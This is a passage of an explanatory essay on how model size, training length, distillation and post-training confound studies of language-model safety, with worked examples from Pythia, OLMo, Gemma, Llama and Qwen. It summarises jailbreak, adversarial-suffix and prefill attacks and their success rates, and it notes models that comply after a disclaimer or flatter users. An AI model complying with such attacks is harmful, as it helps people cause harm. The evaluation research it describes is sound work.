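# Separating the Effects of Scale from Training Choices in Studies of AI Safety Trends

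## What it means to say that a safety property changes with scale

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers usually release these models in several sizes, and many researchers have asked whether the larger ones are safer. "Safer" covers several separate properties, including refusing to help with a crime, resisting prompts written to trick the model, and avoiding sycophancy (flattering a user who is wrong). *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) includes a table of trends showing that the published answers conflict. Some of the conflict is probably real, since different properties need not change in the same way. But some of it arises because "scale" means different things in different studies.

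Two studies from 2026 found opposite relationships between model size and safety. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore a sounding emergency alarm. Another model graded the responses for breaches of medical ethics. Among the 46 models whose weights anyone can download, larger ones tended to break the rules less often. The rank correlation between size and violation rate was −0.357, where −1 would mean that every larger model broke fewer rules than every smaller one. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, found the reverse within a single family, Google's Gemma 3. They generated new harmful prompts from a record of real AI incidents, and the model with 1 billion parameters responded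 safely to 93.8% of them, compared with 85.5% for the one with 27 billion. This can happen when a model opens with an ethical disclaimer and then supplies the harmful content in full, as the larger model did on a separate set of attack prompts.

The hospital study includes models from Meta, Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek, ranging from 0.6 to 685 billion parameters, so a larger model is a different product, often from a different company. The Gemma comparison uses models of different sizes from the same developer and generation. A correlation across the hospital study's models and a difference between the Gemma models measure different things, so they could have opposite signs and both be correct.

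The tests also differ a lot. The small Gemma 3 model that did so well in Deniz and colleagues' study is one of 17 models that broke the rules on more than 80% of the hospital instructions. So different meanings of "scale" cannot fully explain the disagreement.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model's size usually means how many it has. Tokens are the pieces of text it reads and writes, each a word or part of one. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through an enormous body of text, and a training program nudges the parameters so that each next token becomes a little easier to predict. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. A standard approximation is

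C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. Predicting one token costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which adds 4.

Two models can have similar parameter counts but very different training compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested two model families, Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Qwen2.5 had a training set of 18 trillion. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the formula gives 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 2.2 × 10²² operations. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it gives about 1.5 × 10²⁴ if the model saw the whole training set. On that assumption, the Qwen2.5 model has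 only 17% more parameters but used about 70 times as much compute. Most of that gap comes from the number of training tokens per parameter, which is nearly 1,300 for Qwen2.5 and about 25 for Pythia.

Even the parameter count can be ambiguous. DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model in the hospital study, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the smaller number goes in the compute formula. The claim that larger models are safer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether "larger" refers to parameter count or training compute.

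### Base models, chat models and recipes

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer it or produce more questions. Post-training is everything a developer does to the model afterwards. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes its two usual stages. The developer first trains the model on curated pairs of prompts and good responses. In the second stage, preference training, the model writes two responses to the same prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to shift the model towards the preferred kind of answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices, and the developer then trains the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation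 trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a reward model. Post-training produces a chat model, the kind that most people use.

Many safety properties depend heavily on post-training, so a trend with size among chat models may be due to post-training rather than size. Howe and colleagues turned Pythia models into text classifiers, gave them no safety training, and attacked them by adding strings of disruptive tokens to the input. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, attack success rose between the 124-million-parameter and 6.7-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5 chat models, tested on harmful questions, became steadily more resistant with size, which Howe and colleagues credit to their safety training. That explanation is plausible, but the task and model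 family also differed from those in the Pythia experiments.

"Recipe" here means everything in a model's training apart from its size: the data, the schedule, the post-training and the safety work. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) includes size in the recipe, but separating the two makes the next step easier to state.

### Three effects of scale

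An estimand is the exact quantity that a study tries to estimate. König and colleagues write the general form for a change *a* to a training recipe ψ as

τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

In words: take the average outcome *y* with the change, and subtract the average outcome without it. If the change is "make the model ten times larger", the formula still leaves open what happens to the rest of the recipe. Take some invented refusal rates for one developer's models:

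| Model | Recipe | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, this year | tuned for 1 billion | 80% |
| 10 billion parameters, this year | same as for 1 billion | 76% |
| 10 billion parameters, this year | tuned for 10 billion | 90% |
| 10 billion parameters, last year's product | last year's | 70% |

Increasing the model from 1 to 10 billion parameters with the recipe fixed lowers the score by 4 points. Making the same increase and re-tuning the recipe for the new size raises the score by 10 points. A customer who replaces last year's product with this year's tuned 10-billion-parameter model sees a 20-point gain, even though both models have 10 billion parameters.

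The fixed-recipe effect matters to researchers who want to use small models as cheap stand-ins for large ones, and to forecasters asking how safety will change as models grow if safety practices stay the same. But keeping every training setting identical would disadvantage some sizes, because the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) usually falls as models grow. König and colleagues call a rule for adjusting such settings with size a "scaling recipe". Researchers must also choose whether to give every model the same amount of data or the same amount per parameter. The Pythia models each get 300 billion tokens, which is over 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest, with 14 million parameters, and 25 for the largest. Either design could be called "fixed", and the two may give different answers.

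A developer deciding which size to build, and how much safety work to pay for, needs the re-tuned effect, and the definition of that effect has to include the budget. Howe and colleagues also studied adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a model and adds the attacked examples, correctly labelled, to its training data. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but they used more compute. A developer short of attack examples would therefore favour the large model, while one short of computing time might well favour the small one.

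A hospital choosing whether to upgrade, or a regulator watching what the public uses, needs only the difference between successive products as released, regardless of whether size, data or better safety training caused it. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models that read images and text, reports both this difference and a comparison by size. Within Qwen2.5-VL, the attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful prompts that got through, fell from 54.79% at 3 billion parameters to 38.21% at 7 billion. The average rate also fell from version 2 to 2.5 and again to 3. The tested models all had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, so growth in parameters can explain little of the decline across versions. Similarly, in Nakao and Takemoto's data, release date across all 72 models had a rank correlation of −0.612 with violations, newer models being safer. That correlation was stronger than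 the one between size and violations among the open-weight models.

### How size reaches behaviour

All of these estimands share one causal picture. Size affects capability, since a larger model with similar training generally gets more things right. Capability can improve behaviour, because a model must understand a request to see that it is harmful, but it can also worsen it, because a model must be competent to do much harm. Developers choose recipes partly by size, and recipes affect both capability and behaviour. The developer's budget, habits and the year of training influence both size and recipe.

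A mediator is a step on the path from cause to effect, and capability is the obvious one between scale and safety. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the effect can pass through capability. They asked models to write action plans for robots and scored separately whether each plan would work and whether it avoided danger. Among 18 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters went with 26.8 more percentage points of working plans, 12.0 more of plans that were both working and safe, and only 4.5 more of danger avoidance. The models come from different families, so differences in training recipe may explain part of these slopes. The share of safe working plans was close to the product of the other two rates. For Llama at 3 billion parameters, that product is 0.5% × 41.4%, or 0.2%.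 At 405 billion, it is 52.5% × 52.0%, or about 27%. Had danger avoidance stayed at 41.4%, the larger model would still have reached about 22%, so roughly four-fifths of its apparent gain in safety is a gain in competence. Adjusting for capability would remove that part of the gain, and would therefore change the question for someone asking whether a larger planner causes fewer accidents per completed job.

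A confounder is a factor that varies with model size in the sample and also affects the behaviour, but isn't a consequence of size. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a service that sends harder queries to its larger model. The larger model may do worse in the logs even if it would do better on any given query. In safety comparisons, the company is a likely confounder, since the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes safeguards whose effectiveness varies hugely between providers. If the firms with the strongest safeguards also build the largest models, differences between firms will look like an effect of size. Calendar time can also be a confounder. Nakao and Takemoto still found an association with size after adjusting for release date and model family, which is some evidence that size itself matters. But researchers can only adjust for factors that someone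 has recorded, and developers seldom publish how much safety training each size of model received.

Researchers have to choose the estimand before they can decide whether to adjust for the training recipe. The causal picture alone does not settle this. If a developer gives its largest model extra safety training *because* it is the largest, a study of the fixed-recipe effect has to remove the influence of that training. A study of the re-tuned effect should keep it, because the extra training is one of the ways size affects the safety property.

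Publication can also distort apparent trends, because samples include only released models. König and colleagues point to evidence that some labs test many private variants and publish the best score. If a developer held back its large models until they passed a safety test but released small ones untested, its published large models would look safer even if size had no effect on safety.

The effect of size may depend on another factor, and an interaction is how much the effect changes with that factor. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, where a higher score is worse. In generation 2.5, the flagship Pro scored 1.94 and the lighter Flash 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Pro went from 0.23 worse than Flash to about 0.06 better, an interaction of 0.29. Averaging the two generations would make the larger model look worse by roughly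 0.08, which describes neither generation. Pro and Flash may also differ in training recipe, so the gap may not be due to size.

A study therefore starts with the choice of models, because that choice limits which estimands it can target. The researcher then varies training separately from size, where resources allow. Next, the researcher must measure the behaviour in a way that is fair to both small and large models. The results are worth analysing only after these steps.

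## Using models trained alike at every size

Estimating the effect of scale under a fixed training recipe requires models that differ in size and as little else as possible. Commercial model families rarely meet this requirement because developers adjust the data and post-training for each product and seldom publish what they changed. Some research groups have therefore trained controlled suites of models in several sizes, using the same data for each and documenting every setting.

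### How Pythia is built

In *Pythia*, the usual example, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes of base model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a public collection of English text called the Pile. Every model received the same text in the same order. Each training step used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and after 143,000 steps every model had trained on just under 300 billion. At step 50,000, for example, models of every size have trained on the same text, so a difference between two of them can't be due to one having trained on a document that the other hadn't.

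Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the model partway through training) at each size of Pythia model. They also published the exact order of the data, so anyone can return to a checkpoint, change the text that follows, and train again. At four sizes between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Gender stereotyping fell at every size. On one of the two tests, it fell most clearly in the larger models, although these had also been more biased to begin with. Each model's retraining data differed from the original only in the pronouns, so the pronouns almost certainly caused the drop. It is less certain that size made the drop larger, because the Pythia models differ in more than size.

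The suite also includes a second set of models, trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. That version has 207 billion tokens, so the models went through it about one and a half times. A researcher who finds a trend in the first set can check whether it still appears after this modest change in training data.

### What the same data leaves uncontrolled

The settings that Biderman and colleagues published show that the Pythia models differ in more than parameter count, although *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as "varying only in parameter count". In the table, a layer is one round of processing inside the model, and width is how many numbers represent each token as it passes through.

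| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Learning rate | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 512 | 0.0010 | about 4,300 |
| 410 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0003 | about 730 |
| 1.0 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 0.0003 | 300 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 0.0002 | about 210 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 | 25 |

In Pythia, the learning rate falls by design as models get larger, but Biderman and colleagues kept the number of tokens per step the same. They used four to eight times the usual number for models under a billion parameters and reported no trouble from it. So "the same recipe" means that some settings are identical and others follow a rule that depends on size.

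Depth is more awkward because the 1.0-billion-parameter model has more than twice as many parameters as the 410-million model but a third fewer layers. If some safety behaviour depended on depth, the 1.0-billion model would depart from the trend, and a reader might mistake that for a real reversal. Repeating the analysis without that model is a simple check.

The horizontal axis of the graph depends on whether embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, count toward a model's size. They hold about 51 million of the smallest model's 70 million parameters, but only about 4% of the parameters in the 12-billion-parameter model. The largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest with embeddings included, and about 600 times the size with them left out, as Biderman and colleagues recommend. If refusals rose by 10 points across the suite, the rise per tenfold increase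 in size would be 4.5 points with embeddings and 3.6 without.

The biggest uncontrolled difference is how long each model trained for its size. By a common estimate, about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest prediction error for a fixed amount of compute. The 12-billion-parameter model is close to that ratio, at 25, while the 70-million-parameter model trained at more than 200 times that ratio. Comparing the two therefore also compares an ordinary amount of training for a model's size with an extremely large amount.

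### The same tokens, or the same tokens per parameter

For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 100 tokens per parameter. They repeated this for each of 25 text collections, with three random starting points each, for a total of 1,050 models. They used a rule to set the learning rate and the number of tokens per step for each size.

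The two designs lead to different amounts of compute. With *D* tokens at every size, C ≈ 6ND, so ten times the parameters costs ten times the compute. With a fixed ratio *r* of tokens to parameters, *D* = *rN*, and the formula becomes

C ≈ 6rN²

so ten times the parameters costs a hundred times the compute.

Suites with fixed training tokens and suites with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters can also give trends in opposite directions. Suppose that each tenfold increase in parameters lowers a model's refusal rate by 2 points, and each tenfold increase in training tokens raises it by 5. A fixed-token suite will show refusals falling by 2 points per tenfold increase in parameters. A fixed-ratio suite will show them rising by 3, because its larger models also get ten times as much data. That rise is only 1.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, because compute grows a hundredfold when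 parameters and tokens both grow tenfold. All three figures are correct, but they are not interchangeable.

Researchers who want to isolate the effect of extra parameters can train every model on the same number of tokens. A fixed ratio of tokens to parameters is better for forecasters who expect developers to spend a growing budget on both, though they still have to choose a realistic ratio. Magnusson and colleagues chose 100 tokens per parameter because developers often train past the optimum of 20 to get a small model that is cheap to run.

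Pythia and DataDecide also differ in whether larger models see more text relevant to safety. Every Pythia model trained on the same passages about poisons or fraud. In DataDecide, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 times as much text as the 4-million-parameter one, and presumably on about 250 times as many such passages. If the larger model gives more dangerous answers, the extra training text could be the cause.

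Pythia's checkpoints offer a rough way to make both comparisons within one suite. At step 17,000, the 1.4-billion model had trained on about 36 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter, the same ratio as the finished 12-billion model. The match is imperfect because the learning rate schedule was planned for the full 143,000 steps, so the smaller model is only partway through its schedule while the larger one has completed it. Magnusson and colleagues had the same problem, so they used only finished models to estimate how prediction error falls with compute. For ranking text collections, though, unfinished checkpoints did as well as finished models that had used the same compute. Matched checkpoints are therefore probably good enough to show which of two recipes is safer, but less reliable for estimating how much safer.

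### Later suites and post-trained versions

Pythia and DataDecide contain only base models. A researcher who wants to study refusals in chat models has to add the post-training or use a suite that includes it, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo series. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, released with their training data, code, logs and thousands of checkpoints. The institute has also released a 1-billion model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the published stages for all four sizes: the base model, a version after training on curated responses, a version after preference training, and the final chat model. A researcher can use these stages to find where a trend with size first appears.

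| Suite | Sizes | Length of pretraining | Versions released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8, from 70 million to 12 billion | about 300 billion tokens at every size | base |
| DataDecide | 14, from 4 million to 1 billion | 100 tokens per parameter | base, on 25 text collections |
| OLMo 2 | 4, from 1 to 32 billion | about 4 trillion tokens in the main stage at 7 billion | base and each post-training stage |
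| Olmo 3 | 2, at 7 and 32 billion | several stages | base, chat and reasoning |

Models in an open suite may not all be trained the same way. OLMo 2's release lists separate post-training datasets for the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, and the published training sequence for the 1-billion-parameter model includes an additional reinforcement learning stage. Anyone using the chat models to study the effects of size has to compare those datasets first. The open release makes this possible, which is a great advantage over commercial families.

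The OLMo models also trained for much longer. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 4 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage, or roughly 570 per parameter, compared with 43 for the Pythia model of nearly the same size. If a safety trend differs between the two suites, training length is one of the first possible causes to check.

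*Olmo 3* (2025) is even more open, with data, code and checkpoints for every stage, and adds models that write out their reasoning before answering. But it has only two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Two sizes can show a difference but not the shape of a trend, because a straight line fits any two points. *Answering in the User's Variety* lists the 7-billion chat model under Olmo 3 and the 32-billion one under Olmo 3.1, so comparing them may mix a change of recipe with the change of size.

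### Robustness with and without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, used Pythia for the robustness experiments described earlier, which gave conflicting results for film reviews and spam. They took models of ten sizes, including two smaller than any of the original eight, and gave each the same additional training on 20,000 labelled examples per task. Besides film reviews and spam, the tasks were checking whether two passwords matched, comparing the lengths of two words, and two tasks built from human judgements of helpful and harmless answers. All the attacks added disruptive text to the input.

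The researchers chose classification so that small models would have a fair chance. Their smallest model classified at least 98.0% of unattacked emails correctly, and the largest 99.0%. They also counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right before it, which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the attack success rate. When they tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful questions instead, the comparison was no longer fair, because the smallest scored 56% before any attack and the largest 98%. Classification tasks could have a similar problem. The smallest Pythia model scored only 59% on the harmlessness task, not far above guessing, so it is hard to say what a successful attack on it would mean.

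Size alone did not reliably make models better at resisting attacks. Larger Pythia models did no better on the word-length task. Among Qwen2.5 classifiers, size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. None of these classifiers was trained to resist attacks, so differences in such training can't explain the pattern.

Chance might explain some of the spam result. An earlier report on the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), found that changing the random seed, or starting from a slightly earlier checkpoint, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Each Pythia size had only one pretraining run at the time, although nine more now exist for each size up to 410 million parameters (*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data,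 and Scale*, 2025). The spam result should therefore count as evidence that size doesn't guarantee robustness, but only as weak evidence that larger models are less robust.

The effect of model size was much clearer with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute. Each round added only 200 newly attacked examples, so larger models also needed fewer examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

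The 2024 report also suggested that larger models reached a better final level, based on models of up to about 1 billion parameters and at most 30 rounds. The version published in 2025 went up to 12 billion parameters and more rounds, and every size eventually fell below 5%. Howe and colleagues then concluded that large models keep whatever lead they start with but do not extend it. The finding about how quickly models learn from examples still held. Larger models also did better when the disruptive text moved from the end of the input to shortly before the end, but no size did reliably well when it moved to the beginning.

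"The same attack" also needs a definition, because each attempt against a larger model takes more compute. Howe and colleagues measured the attacker's compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain the target. In Pythia, the compute for an attempt and for pretraining both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so an equal number of attempts is roughly the same fraction of pretraining compute at every size. In a suite with fixed tokens per parameter, such as DataDecide, pretraining compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the same fraction would allow ten times as many attempts against a model ten times larger. A researcher who repeated the study on DataDecide without noticing this difference could make large models look fragile.

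### Changing pretraining at four sizes

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, changed pretraining itself, whereas adversarial training comes after it. They split ordinary web text into passages of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier judge whether each was safe. They then inserted each verdict, which they call a safety reflection, after its passage. This taught the model to comment on the safety of its own text as it wrote, and to stop after an "unsafe" verdict. In post-training, they could include similar reflections or leave them out.

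The main model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows how often it complied with harmful requests under an attack that tampers with the start of its answer.

| | Ordinary post-training | Post-training with reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 64.2% | 17.7% |
| Pretraining with reflections | 65.5% | 7.5% |

Including reflections in pretraining had no useful effect under ordinary post-training, but it removed another 10 points when post-training also included them. An experiment that tested only one kind of post-training would not have revealed this interaction.

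Li and colleagues then repeated the comparison at 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters. Models trained on reflections in both stages had the lowest attack success rate at every size, and it stayed low at 4 billion. The gap in recognising unsafe text, however, narrowed with size. Models trained on reflections only in post-training improved quickly as they got larger, but did not catch up with those trained on them in both stages. Li and colleagues think larger models may need fewer examples to learn what counts as unsafe, which would fit what Howe and colleagues found for adversarial training.

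This paired design deals with some of the problems in the Pythia table. At each size, the models with and without reflections have the same depth and width, so those features can't produce the difference between them. They can still affect how the difference changes with size, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the 135-million one. Li and colleagues also give no token budget for the other three sizes in this comparison. If all four trained on 100 billion tokens, the number of tokens per parameter would fall from about 740 at the smallest size to 25 at the largest, and the gap might be narrowing because the larger models trained on fewer tokens relative to their size. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reflections help at each of these sizes, but weaker evidence about how size changes the benefit. The narrowing also makes it risky to assume that the advantage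 in recognising unsafe text would persist at 100 billion parameters.

### Are the models too small?

The main objection to controlled suites is that their models can't do the things that worry people. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia models below 1 billion parameters did poorly on simple arithmetic even with 16 worked examples in the prompt. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters were the only ones whose accuracy came to depend on how often the relevant terms had appeared in training, and this happened only after 45% of training. A study restricted to the smaller models would have missed this effect. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because of poor performance. Doing the same in a safety study would reduce the range of sizes from about 170-fold to 29-fold.

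One reply is to choose tasks that small models can do, as Howe and colleagues did with spam detection. This works, but it tests a different kind of robustness. Resisting disruptive text while sorting email has something in common with resisting a prompt designed to extract dangerous instructions, but the two may respond differently to model size.

Li and colleagues took this idea further by building a small artificial world in which invented drugs cause invented symptoms. Models with the 135-million design learned these facts from scratch and learned to refuse requests for a drug that would cause harm. The researchers then removed every statement that led from a harmful symptom back to its cause. The model could still work out the answer from the remaining facts, and it gave an answer 31% of the time when attacked. This shows that even a tiny model can piece together harmful knowledge from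 harmless text if the facts are simple enough. I find this the most persuasive reply because it reproduces the mechanism at a size where researchers can control everything. It does not measure how often the same thing happens in a large model trained on the web.

DataDecide tests directly whether small models can stand in for larger ones. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked their 25 text collections using models of 150 million parameters, the ranking picked the better of two collections for a 1-billion model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was therefore wrong for about 60 of the 300 possible pairs, even though the models differed in size by less than sevenfold. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Small models predicted results on some easy science questions well with a hundred-thousandth of the compute, while on other tests the predictions were useless until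 compute passed some threshold. All ten tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so it is unknown which of these patterns a safety behaviour would follow.

The objection matters more for some claims than for others. The claim that larger models are always more robust is universal, so one well-controlled counterexample among small models is enough to refute it. A forecast for a model a hundred times larger than any in the suite assumes that the trend continues with no threshold in between, which no existing suite can establish. OLMo 2's chat models narrow the gap in size and ability, since they reach 32 billion parameters and can hold a conversation. But they come in four sizes, and their post-training data may differ between sizes, so they lack some of the control that made Pythia useful.

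## Overtraining and distillation inside released model families

Models in a commercial family, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, share a name but may differ in training as well as size, so the family is not necessarily a controlled suite. Two common ways of making small models more capable, overtraining and distillation, can introduce these differences. Overtraining means using many more training tokens per parameter than would minimise prediction error for the compute spent. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs or output probabilities of a larger one. If the use of either varies with size, it can produce a safety trend that looks like an effect of scale.

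### How long each size trained

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Springer, Goyal and colleagues in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). That is 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the usual optimum of 20. The 70-billion-parameter model gets only about 214 tokens per parameter from the same number of tokens. Google DeepMind's Gemma team chose a different number of tokens for each model size, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The compute figures below come from the formula C ≈ 6ND.

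| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1,000 | 9.6 × 10²² |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 12 trillion | 1,000 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 14 trillion | 519 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

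On these figures, Llama 3 has the same design as Pythia, with both sizes trained on the same number of tokens. Gemma 3's design changes with size. Between 4 and 12 billion parameters, tokens grow in proportion to parameters, so three times the parameters brings nine times the compute. Between 12 and 27 billion, the number of tokens hardly changes, so 2.25 times the parameters brings only 2.6 times the compute. If a safety score depended on compute alone, a graph of that score against size would therefore flatten after 12 billion parameters.

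The smallest Gemma 3 model also lacks the image encoder the others have, and it accepts 32,000 tokens of input instead of 128,000. In the earlier *SSP-Bench* result, the 1-billion-parameter model responded safely more often than the 27-billion-parameter one, but the two models differ in all these ways.

### Overtraining and later fine-tuning

Developers do most safety training after pretraining, so it matters whether long pretraining changes how a model responds to that later training. Springer and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1B, an earlier Allen Institute model with 1 billion parameters. They took checkpoints from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one, or trained it further, on a smaller dataset. One dataset contained human judgements of helpful and harmless answers.

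The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, but the fine-tuned versions did not. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. It performed roughly as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but the experiment can't separate the protective effect of size from that of a lower ratio of tokens to parameters. Training on 3 trillion tokens gives a 1-billion-parameter model 3,000 tokens per parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model about 430. The decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, a ratio that a 7-billion-parameter model would reach only after 17.5 trillion tokens.

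Like Pythia's, these checkpoints came from different points in a single learning rate schedule. To avoid this problem, the researchers trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, from scratch and let each complete its own schedule. Adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. When the researchers picked the best learning rate for each model, long pretraining still hurt performance on some tasks but not others.

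A simplified mathematical model suggests why this happens. Suppose that a model learns features of its data one at a time, strongest first, and that random noise with variance γ² then disturbs every parameter. If the data have *d* dimensions, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the final error by at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

If 2dγ² = 1, a feature of strength 3 can lower the error by as much as 6, while a feature of strength 0.5 raises it by at least 0.25. The model learns weak features late in training, so beyond some point more pretraining makes the disturbed model worse.

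None of these experiments measured refusals. An overtrained model might lose more of its general ability when a developer adds safety training, or lose its safety training more easily when a customer fine-tunes it again. The experiments tested neither possibility, but if either is true, identical post-training could affect the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models differently.

### How distillation passes on behaviour

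In ordinary pretraining, the target at each step is the one token that actually comes next. In distillation, a larger model called the teacher reads the same text and gives a probability to each possible next token, and the smaller student learns to match those probabilities. Google's description of the method in *Gemma 2* (2024) has the student minimise

−Σ P_T(x) log P_S(x)

where P_T(x) and P_S(x) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token *x*, given the text so far.

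If someone asks for help with a crime, the teacher might assign probabilities of 0.7 to "Sorry", 0.2 to "I" and 0.1 to "Sure" as the first word of the answer. A student that initially assigns 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the same words has a loss of 1.23. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student then has the teacher's tendency to refuse, along with its 10% chance of starting to comply.

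Distillation can also happen in post-training. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two phases. In the first, off-policy distillation, the student trains on the teacher's responses. In the second, on-policy distillation, the student generates its own responses, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The second phase can correct mistakes that the student makes but that never appear in the teacher's responses.

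Leaving out the second phase may make a model less safe. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test platform built by the *SSP-Bench* researchers, who used it to run 121 models through 46 tests in nine areas, each scored out of 100. In one comparison, they tested Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters against a version distilled from R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They describe the distillation as purely off-policy. The distilled version scored 73.4 for responding safely to harmful requests, against 96.6 for the original, and 43.9 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into complying), against 55.4.

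The largest fall was in adversarial robustness, from 56.9 to 2.6. The test uses classification questions with two or three possible answers, so guessing should score at least about 33, and a score of 2.6 suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. The platform normally cuts responses off at 2,048 tokens, which could penalise a model that reasons at length before answering. Deniz and colleagues argue that copying the teacher's exact words makes a student overconfident, so that a small change in the input can flip its answer. This may explain part of the fall. By contrast, an R1-distilled version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 65.6 on the same test. The lower score on harmful requests is better evidence that models can lose safety behaviour through distillation.

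### Which sizes developers distilled

| Family | Sizes | Role of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | pretraining and post-training at every size |
| Qwen3, smaller models | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion, and one with 30 billion of which 3 billion are active | post-training, from a larger Qwen3 model |
| Qwen3, larger models | 32 billion, and one with 235 billion of which 22 billion are active | teachers for the smaller models |
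| Qwen3-VL | lightweight models, including 2, 4 and 8 billion | smaller models learn from stronger ones |

Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model was distilled from a teacher and its 32-billion-parameter model served as one, so a safety difference between them could come from either size or post-training. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba also used distillation for the small models in Qwen3-VL, a later family that reads images as well as text. Distillation may therefore account for part of the drop in attack success that *Lingua-SafetyBench* found between Qwen-VL versions.

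Distillation also makes the models in a family less independent of one another. If several students learn from one teacher, a gap in the teacher's safety training can appear in all of them, so the same result at every size may amount to only one independent observation. Gemma 3's scores on harmful requests in aiXamine are 93.8, 93.2, 92.8 and 92.7, from the smallest model to the largest. A shared teacher could explain why the scores are so close, but so could shared reinforcement learning or an easy test.

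### Does safety level off at 4 billion parameters?

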